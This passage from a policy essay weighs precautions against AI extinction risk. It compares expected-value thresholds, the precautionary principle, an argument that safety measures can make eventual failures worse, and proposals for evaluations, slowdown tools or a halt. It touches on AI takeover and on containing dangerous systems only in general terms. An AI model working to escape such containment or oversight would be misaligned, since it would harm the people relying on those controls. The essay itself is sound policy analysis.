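The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would use the rule only if the threat is credible, its probability is unknown, its worst outcome is unacceptable, and the people choosing care little about the benefits they would give up. A halt to AI development clearly fails the last condition, while a modest testing programme might meet it. Sunstein warns that earlier writers treated nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good cases for avoiding the worst outcome, and both examples now look badly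 out of date.

Estimates of how much risk the benefits of AI would justify vary widely. In the baseline model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI raises economic growth to 30% a year and may cause extinction as soon as it takes over. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should develop it only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The experts' 3% is far above this limit, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is slightly above it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without a very large advance in medicine.

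The models probably differ so much because they assume different benefits. Extra income is worth less to people as they become richer, so even explosive growth can't justify much risk of death, while extra decades of life can justify more. Bostrom also considers only people who already exist. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he says he left out the perspective that puts minimising existential risk first. But caring about people now alive doesn't always lead to his conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and one of his worries is that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

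These lost benefits are part of the harm done by a false alarm. They raise the threshold for adopting measures that delay AI by years, but hardly affect it for measures that cause no delay. Some precautions may even protect the benefits. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, rejects policies built solely on speculative fears but warns that a disaster caused by AI could derail progress.

### Precautions that add to the danger

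A precaution can also increase the risk it is supposed to reduce, or create another. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticises the strong form of that principle, under which governments should regulate an activity unless somebody shows that it is safe. He argues that the principle gives no guidance because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so it forbids both. In *A Concluding Note*, the last chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he says that the 2003 invasion of Iraq could turn out to be a precaution that increased danger.

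Sunstein thinks people find the strong principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. For example, they notice losses more than missed gains, and they trust nature more than new technology. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a weaker principle, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures against serious environmental damage. Sunstein's objection doesn't affect this principle, because officials have to look at the risks on both sides to know whether a measure is cost-effective. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the extinction threat from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law, even though the science is unsettled.

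In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work itself may be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Similarly, they argue that if an AI system is bound to fail eventually and will do more harm the more powerful it has become, a safety measure that delays the first failure makes that failure worse.

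Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. A second group hopes to limit the damage when a failure comes, and a third looks beyond the first failure to the whole course of events. Cappelen and colleagues answer the optimists that safety depends on fallible people, and that it requires precision while destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, one lapse at the wrong moment could be catastrophic. They think much the same problems would defeat attempts to limit the damage.

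Cappelen and colleagues' argument is weakest where it assumes that an early failure prevents a later one. Suppose a system without safety measures fails early and kills 10,000 people, while a safer one fails later and kills 10 million. If the early failure ends development, the safety measure increases expected deaths unless it gives at least a 99.9% chance that the later failure never happens. But if developers repair the damage and carry on, the 10 million die either way, and the measure saves 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an early disaster might make a later one less likely, and that AI that seems safe will attract money and become dangerous sooner. They concede that the calculation is then complicated.

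Cappelen and colleagues' argument also assumes that developers will keep building more powerful AI. It doesn't apply to a measure that lets them stop while a failure would still do little harm, and the paper mentions bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible implications. The argument is still a reason to ask whether any safety measure will lead people to build something more powerful than they otherwise would, without removing the danger.

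### Tiny probabilities and unreliable ones

If a harm is large enough, even a minute probability of it can seem to justify almost anything. This is less of a problem when we count only people now alive, because removing a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction saves eight lives in expectation, which justifies very little. The problem becomes serious when we count future people. If 10 quadrillion people might be born, removing the same risk saves 10 million lives in expectation, so anyone who can invent a scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening can demand an enormous sacrifice to prevent it.

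Sunstein asks readers to imagine a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes, all of unknown probability. It could not afford to eliminate them all, so it would have to decide which to take seriously. Gardiner would consider only credible threats, but as Sunstein points out, people who dismiss a threat as unrealistic have already judged its probability. At the tournament's figure of 0.38%, or about one in 263, extinction by AI passes any reasonable test of credibility. A supporter of a measure can avoid most of the objection by checking whether the measure is still worthwhile at 0.38%, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

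Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider all such figures too unreliable to guide policy, offer an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that the effects of policies are also uncertain, and that sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. For instance, limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make it easier to monitor, but fewer researchers could study the models closely. Many applications would also depend on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all. They also give special weight to freedom. They think a state needs a stronger justification for requiring a licence to develop AI than for funding defences against it, because reasonable people reject the beliefs used to justify the licence.

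They would rather build resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protections, mandatory accident reporting, and more technical expertise in government. They call such policies "no regret" because they should help whatever happens with AI.

Resilience cannot help humanity recover from extinction, but it can still help if it stops a smaller disaster from growing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some policies they favour, such as promoting competition and the open release of models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously while preparing to change course. A government that follows this advice still acts on an implicit estimate of how likely superintelligence is.

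### When to act early

Acting without waiting for the evidence is easiest to defend when the action requires little sacrifice, because the threshold may then be below both 3% and 0.38%. It also helps if people can reverse the action once they learn that the alarm was false. A measure that is useful under several views of AI is safer still. Better protection against the theft of AI models, for example, is worth having whether the main danger is an AI takeover or ordinary crime.

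The remaining reason to act early is to learn more about the risk. Suppose a measure costs the equivalent of 10 million lives and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 3%, adopting the measure has an expected net gain of 14 million lives. If the risk is 0.38%, it has an expected net loss of about 7 million. Someone who finds the two figures equally plausible should adopt it, for an expected gain of 3.5 million. If they could first find out which figure was right, they would adopt it only at 3%, and the expected gain would double to 7 million, so the information is worth 3.5 million lives, as much as the measure itself.

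No study can supply all of that information, but even partial evidence is valuable if it could change the decision. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests getting some by requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as the US government has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers could not discover the probability of extinction this way, but they would have to spell out how a disaster might unfold and what it would cost.

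Waiting for information is sometimes a mistake. Sunstein notes that officials may learn an unknown probability by waiting, but people may suffer serious harm in the meantime, and officials who lack the information usually can't calculate whether the wait is worthwhile.

### Tests, brakes and a halt

Three proposals for AI do very differently by these standards.

| Measure | Cost if the alarm is false | Can people reverse it? | Use if the extinction risk is negligible | What people would learn |
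|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund independent evaluations of AI models | Low | Yes | High, for security and reliability | What current models can do and how well people can control them |
| Build the ability to slow development | Low until somebody uses it | Mostly, though governments may not give up new powers | Moderate | Whether rivals can check that each other has slowed |
| Halt development immediately | High, and higher the longer it lasts | They can resume, but not recover the lost time | Low | Little, unless researchers use the time well |

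Suppose an evaluation programme costs $1 billion, and that the same money could save 200,000 lives elsewhere at $5,000 each. If the extinction risk is 3%, the programme breaks even by removing 1/1,200 of that risk. If the risk is 0.38%, it has to remove 1/152. Both requirements are modest, even without counting the other benefits of knowing what a model can do. The programme would also address a complaint from several respondents to the national security survey, who said the US government can't test AI systems independently and has to trust the companies that sell them.

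Evaluations reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found broad agreement among respondents that no framework exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. A reassuring result could also do harm if it encouraged developers to build more powerful systems than the test had covered. Evaluators who raise the alarm too readily may lose the public's trust.

The second proposal would make it easier to act on a warning. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories say that AI development could soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop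 technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

They want an "option to buy time" but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree to build that option. Tests and the ability to slow down are more useful together. In the earlier example, learning that 3% was right would be useless if nobody could then carry out the measure.

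Some signatories want more than the statement requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that survival requires coordination to slow the race. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The main objection is that tools for slowing everyone could be abused to protect today's leading companies from new competitors or to give governments lasting control over research, the kind of concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. That is a reason to decide in advance who may use the tools, on what evidence and for how long.

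Support for slowing AI development has grown beyond the signatories. *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that several executives had endorsed a slowdown for safety reasons by September. The survey that Sandle reported counts researchers who want to slow development together with those who want to stop it. Slowing and stopping need separate arguments because stopping has much greater downsides.

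About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year halt delays advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. The halt then results in 6 million deaths, and to be worthwhile it has to lower the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. This reduction is a fortieth of the experts' 3% estimate, but a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.38%. In the 2023 project, it is less than half a percent of the concerned group's estimate and more than 60% of the sceptics'. If the delayed advances would have prevented all 60 million deaths, the halt would have to remove more than a quarter of a 3% risk, and it could not be worthwhile at 0.38% even if it removed the risk entirely.

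Whether a halt would reduce the risk that much depends on what people do with the year. If researchers learn how to control the next generation of systems, the reduction could be large. If everyone just waits, they will face the same danger a year later, and if only some developers stop, less careful ones may take the lead. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and in many versions of his model the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers could then study the dangerous system itself, but they would have to keep it contained. A halt would be easier to justify if governments could verify it, researchers had a specific problem to solve during it, and there were a fixed date for deciding whether to continue.
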